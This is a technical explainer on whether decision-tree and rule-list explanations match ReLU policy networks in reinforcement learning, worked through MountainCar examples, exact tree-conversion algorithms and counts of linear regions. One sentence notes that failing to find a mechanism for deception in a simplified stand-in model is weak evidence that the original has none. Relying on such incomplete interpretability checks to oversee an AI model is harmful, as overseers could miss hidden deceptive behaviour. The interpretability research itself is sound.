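# Whether a rule or tree explanation matches the decision boundary of an over-parameterised policy network

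## What it means for an explanation to match a policy network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards discounted to count for less. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this mapping. The network's behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read as a strategy, so researchers rewrite such networks as decision trees or lists of if-then rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that learn a readable stand-in for an existing policy, half of which use decision trees. Whether the stand-in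 matches the network depends on how one defines a match.

### A policy network with one hidden unit

MountainCar, a standard exercise from 1990, is small enough to draw. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and can only reach a flag on the right-hand hill by rocking back and forth. *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks, defines the observation as two numbers, a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The actions are to push left, idle or push right. Each episode starts with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, and ends when it reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, so without discounting a car that arrives in 120 steps has a return of −120.

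Most of the networks discussed here consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With two inputs, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). One or more layers of these hidden units feed an output layer, which gives each action a score. The agent takes the action with the highest score, an operation called argmax, and breaks ties in a fixed order.

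Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, work through a MountainCar example with a single hidden unit. The unit outputs the velocity v when v is positive and zero otherwise, and the scores are 0.001 for left, 0 for idle and max(0, v) for right. The policy takes the action with the highest score, so it never idles, and it pushes right when v exceeds 0.001 and left otherwise. In effect, it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

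On a chart of velocity against position, the horizontal line v = 0.001 is the decision boundary, where the chosen action changes. It separates two decision regions, one for left and one for right. The ReLU also divides the inputs at v = 0, where the formula for the scores changes but the action doesn't. Each side of v = 0 is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes one linear formula.

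Many training methods have the network output action probabilities, from which the agent samples while it learns. In use, the agent often takes the most probable action instead, which is called the argmax policy. An explanation has to target one or the other. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, aims to reproduce the argmax policy. The choice matters in practice. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built rules from sampled actions, tested them under argmax, and found that picking among conflicting rules by confidence did worse than picking at random. When the rules were rebuilt from argmax actions, picking by confidence did better.

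### More units than the behaviour needs

Here, a policy network is over-parameterised if it has more hidden units than the smallest network that would choose the same actions. The one-unit network above is over-parameterised because a network with no hidden units, in which the ReLU is removed and the score for right is v itself, makes all the same choices. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common default, would have 512 hidden units and 67,331 weights and constants for the same two inputs and three actions.

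*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) uses "over-parameterised" in a similar way. It trains "student" networks to copy a "teacher", and calls a student over-parameterised if at least one of its layers has more hidden units than the teacher's. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word more often refers to the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) surveys the theory of models with more adjustable parameters than training examples, while *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) lists several definitions and finds none that everyone accepts. A network can be over-parameterised in one of these two senses but not the other. Chang and colleagues trained their controllers for ten million steps. A 67,331-parameter network trained for that long would get roughly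 150 steps per parameter, so it would not count as over-parameterised by the data-based measure, however many idle units it had.

Policy networks are normally larger than they need to be because practitioners start from default sizes before anyone knows how small the finished policy could be. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two or three layers of 64 to 256 units as typical. The extra capacity also helps during training. *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, 2021) found that learning by trial and error takes more weights than imitating a finished expert. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) traced the poor results of small policy networks mostly to the worse data they collect.

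### Trees, rule lists and two kinds of test

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, from the root down to a leaf that names an action. The one-unit network gives this tree: if v is zero or less, push left; otherwise, if v is 0.001 or less, push left; otherwise push right. The tree has three leaves, and the path to each leaf is a rule. A rule list puts rules in order and applies the first whose conditions hold. Two rules are enough here: if v is greater than 0.001, push right; otherwise push left. The last rule has no conditions, so every input gets an action.

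The test "v > 0.001" is axis-aligned because it uses only one input variable. An oblique test uses a weighted sum of several, for example "position + 10 × velocity > −0.3". A car at position −0.5 passes that test at velocity 0.03 and fails it at 0.01. On the chart, the test's boundary is a sloping line, which axis-aligned tests can only approximate with a staircase.

Axis-aligned rules approximate an oblique boundary with a staircase, and a finer staircase needs more rules. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each of d input variables is cut into B intervals, the number of rules required grows at least as fast as B^(d−1), while the disagreement with the network shrinks at the rate 1/B. A staircase ten times finer therefore takes on the order of ten times as many rules with two inputs, and a thousand times as many with four. Oblique boundaries are common; *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic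 Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, shows them alongside axis-aligned ones in a network trained to play the video game Pong. Oblique tests keep the rule count down, but each test is harder to read, because a weighted sum of position and velocity, let alone of forty sensor readings, usually isn't a quantity people have a name for.

### Three claims under one word

People who call an explanation faithful may be claiming any of three things.

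The weakest kind of match is agreement on visited states, meaning that the explanation and the network choose the same action in the states the agent reaches. Garrido-Merchán measures this by giving each state s a weight d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The weights sum to one. The disagreement rate is the total weight of the states where the two actions differ, and a rate of zero means that they never differ in any state the agent reaches.

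Agreement on every input is a stronger claim than agreement on visited states, because it covers all observations in a stated domain, including those that no episode has ever produced. The claim that the explanation performs the same internal computation, reaching the action by the same steps as the network, is stronger still. An explanation that performs the same computation agrees with the network on every input, and therefore on the visited states. But an explanation can agree on the visited states and differ elsewhere, or agree on every input and compute the action differently.

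MountainCar shows why agreement on visited states is not enough. We can add a rule to the top of the two-rule list above: if position is 0.5 or more, push left. A standard episode ends at 0.5, so the agent never has to act there, and the disagreement rate on visited states is exactly zero. But the observation space extends to 0.6, and the network pushes right in about half of the strip between 0.5 and 0.6. Inputs drawn evenly from the whole space would reveal a disagreement a little under 3% of the time. The mismatch is harmless in the standard task, but MountainCar has a setting for the velocity required at the flag, which is zero by default. If it is raised, a slow car can cross 0.5 and have to keep acting inside the strip, where the explanation is wrong.

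The same thing happens with less artificial examples. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared networks with simplified versions of themselves and found that these behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but less so on unfamiliar kinds, such as programming languages absent from training.

An explanation can also agree with a network on every input without doing the same internal computation. If we add two hidden units to the one-unit network, both computing max(0, position + 0.5), and connect them to the score for left with weights +1 and −1, their contributions always cancel. The two-rule list still gives the right action on every possible input, but it doesn't mention position, even though the network now computes something from position at every step. Martinelli and colleagues show that cancelling groups like this one are one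 of the few forms that surplus units can take in a perfect copy of a smaller network.

The difference matters when someone edits the network, because the rule list, though correct about every action of the original network, does not show what an edit will do. Suppose an engineer trusts the rule list, concludes that position plays no part, and deletes the unit with weight −1 to save computation. At position 0 and velocity 0.05, the score for left is now 0.501 against 0.05 for right, so the car pushes left where it used to push right.

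Some explanation methods don't try to reproduce the network's computation. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train a tree to imitate a network's outputs and say that the tree "works in a completely different way". Methods that do try to reproduce the computation can fail. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a kind of sparse replacement network, used to trace the internal steps of language models, on a toy problem with a known mechanism. The replacement reproduced the behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The usual penalty for complexity encouraged this, so preferring the shortest explanation that fits can favour an unfaithful one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that, in safety work, failing to find a mechanism for deception in a stand-in model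 is weak evidence that the original has none.

### Two arguments for trusting a rule explanation

Defenders of a tree or rule list tend to rely on one of two arguments. The argument from exact equivalence goes like this:

1. A ReLU network computes one linear formula on each linear region, and inequalities on the input mark out every region.
2. A conversion procedure can derive these inequalities from the weights and arrange them as the tests of a tree, with the network's action at each leaf.
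3. The tree therefore chooses the network's action on every input.
4. Anything that chooses the same action on every input is the same policy, and a tree shows the reasons for each choice.
5. So the tree is the network in readable form, and it explains the network completely.

Proofs support steps 1 to 3. Chang and colleagues prove that a tree can choose the same action as the network for every real-valued input. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a tree can also reproduce the network's numerical outputs, which is a stronger condition than matching its actions. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) conclude that such trees can serve as "ground truth explanations" once simplified into measures of how much each input matters. They also concede that the trees, which need oblique tests, may be too complex to understand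 without this simplification.

The problem is in step 4, which infers that the tree shows the network's reasons because the two agree on every input. Showing the reasons would require the same internal computation, and the cancelling units show that agreement doesn't guarantee this. An exact conversion does keep some trace of the network's inner workings, because it adds a test wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. For the enlarged MountainCar network, the tree would test whether position exceeds −0.5 and then give the same action either way. Simplifying the tree would merge those branches and remove the trace.

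The argument from rule counting starts from the size of the result:

1. The network has more units than its behaviour needs.
2. Rewriting it produces only a few rules.
3. If the surplus units made a difference to the behaviour, more rules would have come out.
4. So the surplus units add nothing, and the short explanation is complete.

Several papers give evidence that behaviour can be much simpler than the network that produces it. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) compressed the parameters of policy networks by up to five orders of magnitude while retaining most of the range of behaviours. They conjecture that the complexity of behaviour depends on the environment rather than on network size. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) reports policy networks 77% smaller on average with no significant loss of performance. *Designing Interpretable Approximations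 to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes replacing a 1,419-parameter network for MountainCar with a 190-parameter tree that performed similarly.

But similar performance means similar return, and two policies can get the same return while choosing different actions in the same state. "Adds nothing" is also too strong, because the extra weights help the agent find a good policy during training. Another problem is that step 3 assumes the number of rules depends on the network. That is plausible for a tree computed from the weights. But Frosst and Hinton choose the size of their tree before they train it, so a small number of rules reflects their choice and would be the same for a far more complicated network.

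## Converting a policy network exactly into a decision tree

An exact conversion computes a tree from the network's weights, without training or any record of the agent's behaviour. The procedure of Chang and colleagues suits a policy with discrete actions well, because each leaf of their tree names an action. They call the tree "soft" because each node passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and sends the input right if the result exceeds 0.5. But the result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so every node is an ordinary oblique test.

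### Growing the tree

Each node has a region, the set of inputs that reach it. At each node, the algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and looks for a formula for each unit's pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU. This formula is the same everywhere for units in the first hidden layer, but in later layers it depends on what the earlier units do within the region. If a unit's pre-activation is positive throughout the region, its output has the same formula as its pre-activation. If the pre-activation is never positive there, the output is zero. If it is positive for only some inputs in the region, the unit's output has no single formula there, and neither do the pre-activations that depend on it.

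The algorithm then applies the first of these rules whose condition holds:

1. If some hidden unit can be on for part of the region and off for the rest, split the region by testing whether that unit's pre-activation is positive. Where several units qualify, take one from the earliest layer.
2. If every hidden unit is either on throughout or off throughout, but two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the region, split the region where their scores are equal.
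3. If one action has the highest score throughout, make the node a leaf and give it that action.

After a split, the algorithm follows the left branch down to a leaf, then backtracks to fill in the right branches. Splitting on units in the earliest layer first guarantees that each test has a complete formula. Each split also fixes that unit's state for the rest of the path, so no path tests the same hidden unit twice.

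The first two rules depend on whether a region contains any input that meets a further condition. Both the region and the condition are defined by linear inequalities, so linear programming can check this by either finding a point that satisfies them all or showing that none exists. The algorithm doesn't create branches that no input can reach.

In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies a region's inequalities. They set the quantity to be maximised or minimised to zero, so the program only tests whether a solution exists. Linear programs accept conditions such as v ≥ 0 but not v > 0, so a flat region, which has no interior, can pass this test. A second linear program can detect such regions by finding the largest margin, capped at 1, by which some point satisfies every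 inequality. The region has an interior if the margin is positive, is flat if it is zero, and is empty if it is negative. For the MountainCar conditions v > 0 and v ≤ 0.001, the largest margin is 0.0005, at v = 0.0005. For v > 0.002 and v ≤ 0.001, it is −0.0005, so no input can satisfy both.

Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers in under 60 seconds. The controllers were small networks for MountainCar and for CartPole, a task with four input variables in which a cart has to balance a pole.

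### The one-unit network, step by step

In the MountainCar network from the previous section, the hidden unit outputs max(0, v), and the scores are 0.001 for left, 0 for idle and max(0, v) for right.

The root region contains every combination of position and velocity. The unit's pre-activation is v, which can be positive or not, so rule 1 splits the region at v = 0.

In the branch with v ≤ 0, the unit outputs zero, so the three scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. Left has the highest score everywhere in this region, so the branch becomes a leaf under rule 3.

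In the branch with v > 0, the unit is on and outputs v, so the scores are 0.001 for left, 0 for idle and v for right. No unsettled units remain, so rule 1 doesn't apply. The policy never picks idle, because 0 is less than 0.001. It picks left if v is at most 0.001 and right if v is larger. Both cases are possible in this region, so rule 2 splits it at v = 0.001, and each side becomes a leaf.

| Region | Scores for left, idle, right | Action |
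|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 0 | 0.001, 0, 0 | left |
| 0 < v ≤ 0.001 | 0.001, 0, v | left |
| v > 0.001 | 0.001, 0, v | right |

Two of the three leaves name the same action, because the algorithm splits on units before it compares actions.

At v = 0.001 exactly, left and right have the same score. Chang and colleagues break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, which is left, so the test must send v = 0.001 to the left-pushing leaf. Their printed formula for this node subtracts the scores in the opposite order. Taken literally, it would group v = 0.001 with the velocities at which the car pushes right, so the tree would not match the network exactly, though it would differ only at this velocity.

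### Effective weights along a path

With one hidden layer, the tree's tests use the network's weights directly. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers have already passed through ReLUs, so the algorithm has to rewrite each pre-activation in terms of the original observation x.

Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and constants of layer k. Suppose that the tests along a path have settled which units in layer k are on. Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. On this path, applying the ReLUs of layer k is the same as multiplying by Dₖ. The effective weights Vₖ and effective constants cₖ then follow from one layer to the next:

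V₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ Vₖ

cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ cₖ + bₖ₊₁

Throughout the region, the pre-activations of layer k equal Vₖx + cₖ. The test for a unit is whether its row of this expression is positive. At the output layer, this expression gives the action scores. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* gives an equivalent formula, multiplied out over all layers, and credits it to a 2020 paper by Sudjianto and colleagues.

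Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, work through a small case with numbers. Their network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The three pre-activations are:

- −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
- 0.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.6
- x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

The output unit multiplies the three ReLU outputs by −2, −2.4 and 1.2, sums the products and adds 1.4. For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, the pre-activations are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is active. The effective output weights are therefore 1.2 × (1, −0.1) = (1.2, −0.12), and the effective constant is 1.2 × 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.84. The tree computes 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.12 × (−0.5) + 2.84 = 3.5, which matches the network's output of 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5.

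Suppose the network takes one action when its output is positive and a second action otherwise. The path above then ends with the test 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84 > 0. Every input on this path passes the test, because the last hidden unit is on and the other two are off, which keeps the output above 1.4. The basic procedure of Orfanos and Lelis still creates a leaf for the second action, although a linear program would show that no input can reach it.

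The path on which all three units are off is also impossible. The first pre-activation, plus about 0.53 times the second, plus about 2.59 times the third, always equals about 3.03, so at least one of them must be positive. Checking all eight on-off combinations in the same way shows that only 10 of the full tree's 16 leaves are reachable. Removing the other six does not change the function, because no input reaches them.

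### Why the tree equals the network on every input

The proof by Chang and colleagues uses induction over the layers. At every leaf, the formulas for the first hidden layer are W₁x + b₁, which is what the network computes.

Suppose that the formulas for layer k match the network's pre-activations for every input in the leaf's region. No unit in this layer can be on for some of these inputs and off for others, or rule 1 would have split the region again. Each unit's output is therefore either its formula or zero across the whole region, as with the ReLU. The next layer combines these outputs using the network's weights and constants, so its formulas match too. Repeating this step up to the output layer shows that the formulas there give the network's score for every action.

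Every test sends an input either left or right, so each input reaches exactly one leaf. That leaf holds the action with the highest score, which is the action the network takes if both break ties the same way. The tree and the network therefore choose the same action for every input, and the proof does not depend on data.

The induction shows that the scores agree before it shows that the actions do, so a tree that keeps the score formulas in its leaves also reproduces the network's numerical output. Orfanos and Lelis prove this for a network with one output unit. They follow a single input down the tree, rather than fixing a leaf, and show that the value at each node matches the corresponding unit. For several actions, they add comparisons at the bottom of the tree, first between the scores of actions 1 and 2, then between the winner and action 3, and so on. They also extend the theorem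 to densely connected networks, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* proves the result geometrically. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat surface and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Later units divide the resulting pieces further, and each piece is the overlap of several half-spaces. The theorem guarantees that an equivalent tree exists, but finding and storing all the pieces is a separate problem, as the paper acknowledges.

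The theorem formalises the claim in the title of Caglar Aytekin's 2022 paper, *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. The paper covers feedforward, convolutional and single-layer recurrent networks, and later constructions reuse its effective-weight matrices. Monke and colleagues think earlier work may not be fully rigorous, for example in how it handles constants.

### Differences between the constructions

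*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) describes EC-DT, a method that builds a full tree with one level for each hidden unit. It writes out the conditions along every path, then deletes any rule whose conditions contradict each other. In the paper's example, a network that computes the exclusive-or of two binary inputs has four on-off combinations of its hidden units, one of which is impossible. The drawback is that EC-DT must build the full tree before it can delete any rules, and each extra hidden unit doubles the number of paths.

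Logemann and Veith avoid this with the NN2EQCDT algorithm. Before adding a node, it checks whether the new test is compatible with all the tests above it, and if not, it skips that subtree. They first used a general logic solver for these checks and later switched to linear programming, which is faster. At the end, the algorithm removes any remaining test that has the same result for every input. The method is close to that of Chang and colleagues, except that the leaves hold linear formulas instead of actions, so it also suits policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to push the car.

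*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) also keeps the output layer in the leaves, but uses the tree to split a policy into sub-policies. It treats every node, including internal ones, as a sub-policy, so a network with one hidden layer of six units yields 127.

Monke and colleagues' method, RENTT, extends the conversion to more types of network. It handles bias terms by adding an extra input that always equals 1. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across an image. Its pre-activations are weighted sums, so RENTT rewrites the layer as one large matrix. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each patch of its input, so the tree compares every pair of values in the patch, which takes six comparisons for a patch of four.

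Recurrent networks carry information from one time step to the next, so a policy can use earlier observations. RENTT unrolls such a network over a fixed number of steps and gives the tree a level for each unit at each step. The tree then takes the whole sequence of observations as input, so a rule may combine the car's current velocity with its position ten steps ago.

RENTT also runs much faster than EC-DT. On three classification datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for EC-DT. Much of the speedup comes from building only the branches that the training data reach, which weakens the guarantee.

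### EC-DT compared with fitted rules

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often EC-DT and several fitted explanations agreed with the network. Most of their 20 problems were ordinary classification tasks, but two involved policy networks for a simulated sheepdog, which learned either to collect stray sheep or to drive the flock towards a target. Each network had four inputs and two hidden layers of five units, and its output was one of four directions of movement. These two tasks had no test set, so Nguyen and colleagues sampled random states within the environment's limits.

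C5 is a standard algorithm for fitting axis-aligned trees. LIME and Anchor explain individual decisions, and the study pooled these explanations into rule sets. Extended C-Net, a second method by the same team, uses the network's weights for most of the tree but fits a C5 tree to the last hidden layer. The figures below are average percentages of agreement with the network.

| Problem | C5 | LIME | Anchor | Extended C-Net | EC-DT |
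|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting sheep | 94.16 | 95.35 | 94.74 | 99.45 | 100 |
| Driving sheep | 92.67 | 94.27 | 93.51 | 98.34 | 100 |
| Points near a circular boundary | 97.47 | 89.10 | 96.85 | 98.63 | 100 |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 84.89 | 71.45 | 78.83 | 86.84 | 100 |
| Room occupancy | 99.95 | 83.67 | 88.85 | 99.96 | 100 |

EC-DT scored 100% on all 20 problems. The theory predicts this score, so the result is mainly a check on the implementation. The other methods' errors are more informative. On the driving task, the C5 tree chose a different direction from the network in about 7% of the sampled states. Extended C-Net differed in less than 2%, and all of that error must come from the one layer where it fits a tree instead of calculating one.

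On the room-occupancy data, a C5 tree that did somewhat better than average could have scored 100% without being equal to the network. EC-DT's score on the circular-boundary problem also needs careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues pruned all the trees for that problem, including EC-DT's, with C5's method, which uses data to decide which branches to cut. The argument that EC-DT's tree equals the network doesn't cover a tree pruned this way.

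A tree can also lose its exactness through a programming error. In the printed pseudocode for EC-DT, the two inequality signs are swapped, so units that are off get the condition "greater than zero". Copying it literally produces the wrong rules. Comparing the tree with the network on a few thousand random inputs is an easy way to catch such errors, but it can't replace the proof.

### Conditions for exact equality

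The hidden units must be piecewise linear, meaning their output is a straight line on each of a finite number of intervals. This includes ReLUs and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Orfanos and Lelis handle a leaky unit by passing the scaled formula down the left branch, where an ordinary ReLU would pass zero.

Exact conversion doesn't work for tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose a policy gives one action the score tanh(x₁) and another the score 0.5 × tanh(x₂). The decision boundary is a curve that flattens out as x₂ grows, with x₁ approaching about 0.55. No finite tree of linear tests can follow it exactly. Monke and colleagues note that one can replace the tanh curve with short straight pieces, but the tree then matches only the approximation. Each unit also needs a branch for every piece,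 which soon makes the tree too large to build.

Tanh is a problem only in the hidden layers. At the output, the tree can apply it to the result of the leaf's formula, as Orfanos and Lelis do for continuous actions. If the policy takes the action with the highest score, applying tanh to every score doesn't change which action it takes, because tanh preserves their order.

This condition rules out many policies trained with default settings. Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement learning library, uses tanh hidden units by default for PPO and A2C, two widely used methods that train a policy directly, when the observation is a list of numbers. It uses ReLUs for DQN, TD3 and SAC, which rely on estimates of each action's return. RLlib, another large library, also has tanh as its general default. Anyone who wants an exact tree therefore needs to choose the activation before training. Orfanos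 and Lelis used Stable-Baselines3 with ReLUs for all but one of their tasks, where they used leaky ReLUs.

The tree of Chang and colleagues gives the argmax action, so another condition for an exact match is that the agent doesn't sample its actions. Suppose an agent sampled from the one-unit MountainCar network by applying softmax to its scores, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At v = 0.05, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0.05, and the probabilities are about 33% for left, 33% for idle and 34% for right. The tree gives "right", but the sampling agent would do something else about two times in three. A tree with score formulas in its leaves avoids this problem, because applying softmax to those formulas recovers the probabilities.

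The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The tree multiplies the weights together in advance, while the network applies them one layer at a time, so the two can round differently. In experiments, Monke and colleagues found that the network and the tree had equal outputs "up to machine precision". A difference this small rarely matters for continuous actions, but it can change which discrete action is chosen when an input is very close to a decision boundary.

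Gymnasium, for example, supplies MountainCar observations as 32-bit numbers, and the 32-bit number closest to 0.001 is about 0.00100000005. If the one-unit network uses 32-bit numbers throughout, a velocity with this value ties with the score for left, and the car pushes left. If the tree stores its threshold as a 64-bit number, the threshold is closer to 0.001 and the velocity exceeds it, so the tree's action is to push right. Linear programming software is also inexact, since it tolerates tiny violations of the inequalities and may wrongly classify a very thin region as empty or non-empty.

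Finally, the tree may be exact only on part of the input space. Leaving out impossible observations is often sensible. Logemann and Veith add the limits of the observation space to every check, which produces a smaller tree that is still exact within those limits. For MountainCar, this removes any branch that requires a velocity above 0.07.

RENTT builds branches only for the on-off patterns that occur in its training data. The formulas on those branches are exact, but an input with a new pattern has no branch until someone adds one. For a policy network, the training data would usually be states that the agent has visited, so the missing branches would be those for unfamiliar situations. Orfanos and Lelis test a similar shortcut that drops every branch the policy doesn't use while it runs. The trees for policies with 32 hidden units shrink from a depth of 32 to an estimated 8 to 12. They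 correctly describe the result as an approximation.

An experiment by Logemann and Veith on a simulated power grid shows how much the choice of input domain can matter. Their policy network takes voltages across the grid as input and controls the output of a solar installation. They limited the inputs to a box around the values that occurred in the simulation. Within that box the network had only two linear regions, and almost all the simulated observations fell into one of them. In that region, each of the two outputs is a weighted sum of the voltages. This two-region description is exact inside the box, but it doesn't cover how the controller would behave if a fault pushed the voltages outside it.

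The control software also changes the weighted sums that the network outputs before they reach the equipment. It applies a tanh, rescales and clips the results, and adjusts them to what the solar inverter can deliver at that moment. An exact tree for the network omits these steps unless someone adds them. If the software also rescales observations before they enter the network, the tree's thresholds are in rescaled units, and a reader who takes them for real velocities or voltages will misread the rules.

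## Counting the rules a network contains

The number of rules in a policy network can be defined as the number of leaves in the exact tree, activation patterns, linear regions or decision regions. An activation pattern is an on-off combination of hidden units that occurs for at least one input. These definitions are equally justified, but they can all give different numbers for the same network.

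### One network, several counts

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions of a linear region in common use, no two of them equivalent. Their first example is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units. Its output is

f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

The output is −y wherever y is negative. Where y is positive, the output is 0 to the left of the vertical axis, and to the right of the axis it is −x above the diagonal y = x and −y below it.

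Suppose this network defines a policy in which the agent takes action A when the output is positive and action B otherwise. Since min(0, −x) is never positive, the agent takes action A exactly when y is negative.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Activation regions: sets of inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation regions: activation regions that have an interior | 5 |
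| Convex regions: the fewest convex pieces that fit together and have one formula each | 4 |
| Open connected regions: connected pieces with one formula, without their borders | 3 |
| Closed connected regions: the same, with their borders | 3 |
| Affine regions: all inputs with the same formula, connected or not | 3 |
| Leaves of the converted tree | 7 |
| Decision regions | 2 |

One unit in the first hidden layer is on when y is positive, and another is on when y is negative. Both are off when y is exactly zero, so the left and right halves of the horizontal axis are activation regions with no width. An agent can be in such a region in practice, because every MountainCar episode starts with a velocity of exactly zero.

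The network outputs −y on three of the five proper activation regions. Together, these regions form one connected area with a corner that points inwards. A convex piece can't have such a corner, so covering the area takes two convex pieces.

Open and closed connected regions differ when two areas with the same formula barely touch. For example, the function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plane, which meet only at the origin. Together they form one closed connected region but two open ones. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for any network, the six counts never increase down the list from activation regions to affine regions.

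The tree built by Chang and colleagues has one leaf for each activation region, plus extra leaves wherever a region contains more than one action. For the one-unit MountainCar network, which has two activation regions, the tree has three leaves. Decision regions can also outnumber linear regions. For example, a network without hidden units computes its scores with a single linear formula but can still choose between three actions.

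Activation regions and proper activation regions depend on how the network is built, whereas the other four kinds of region depend only on the function it computes. Over-parameterisation can therefore increase the number of activation regions without changing the function. Adding the two cancelling units from the earlier example to the one-unit MountainCar network raises the number of activation regions from two to four and the number of leaves from three to six, while the numbers of affine regions and decision regions both stay at two.

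Stargalla and colleagues ask researchers to state which definition of a region they use, but don't recommend one. They trace several small errors in the literature to confusion between definitions. For example, one counting algorithm was intended for closed connected regions, but its method suits open connected ones.

### How many regions a network can have

A single hidden layer of 64 units has 2^64 conceivable on-off patterns, or about 1.8 × 10^19. With few inputs, hardly any of them can occur. Each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and so on. With m units and n inputs, m hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

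C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

With two inputs, one can check this formula by drawing the lines one at a time. The tenth line crosses at most nine earlier lines, which cut it into at most ten segments. Each segment splits one existing region in two, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. Starting from one region, 64 lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081. The limit is 679,121 with four inputs and about 2.1 × 10^15 with 17. With 64 or more inputs, all 2^64 patterns are possible.

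For deeper networks, Chang and colleagues apply the same formula layer by layer. The second layer's units also divide each of the first layer's regions along hyperplanes, so the limits for the layers multiply. Choosing among *a* actions adds at most *a* − 1 comparisons to any path, which multiplies the number of leaves by at most 2^(*a*−1). For a MountainCar network with three actions and two hidden layers of 64 units each, the limit is 4 × 2,081², or about 17 million leaves.

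Chang and colleagues describe the size of their tree as polynomial in the width of the widest hidden layer. This is true only because the number of inputs and the depth are held fixed. If each of h hidden layers has w units, and w is much larger than the number of inputs n, the bound grows roughly as w^(n×h). For a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 2^4 = 16 with MountainCar's two inputs and by about 2^8 = 256 with CartPole's four. With 17 inputs, the factor approaches 2^34, or about 17 billion, as the layers widen.

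The table compares the number of conceivable patterns with the maximum number of activation regions the bound allows, before any region is split between actions. The last column gives the smallest share of patterns that a conversion must be able to discard.

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Conceivable patterns | Activation regions, at most | Share discarded, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
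| 2 | 8 | 256 | 37 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 65,536 | 1,369 | 97.9% |
| 2 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2,081 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 64, 64 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4,330,561 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 163 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 65,536 | 26,569 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 679,121 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 64, 64 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4.6 × 10^11 | over 99.9% |

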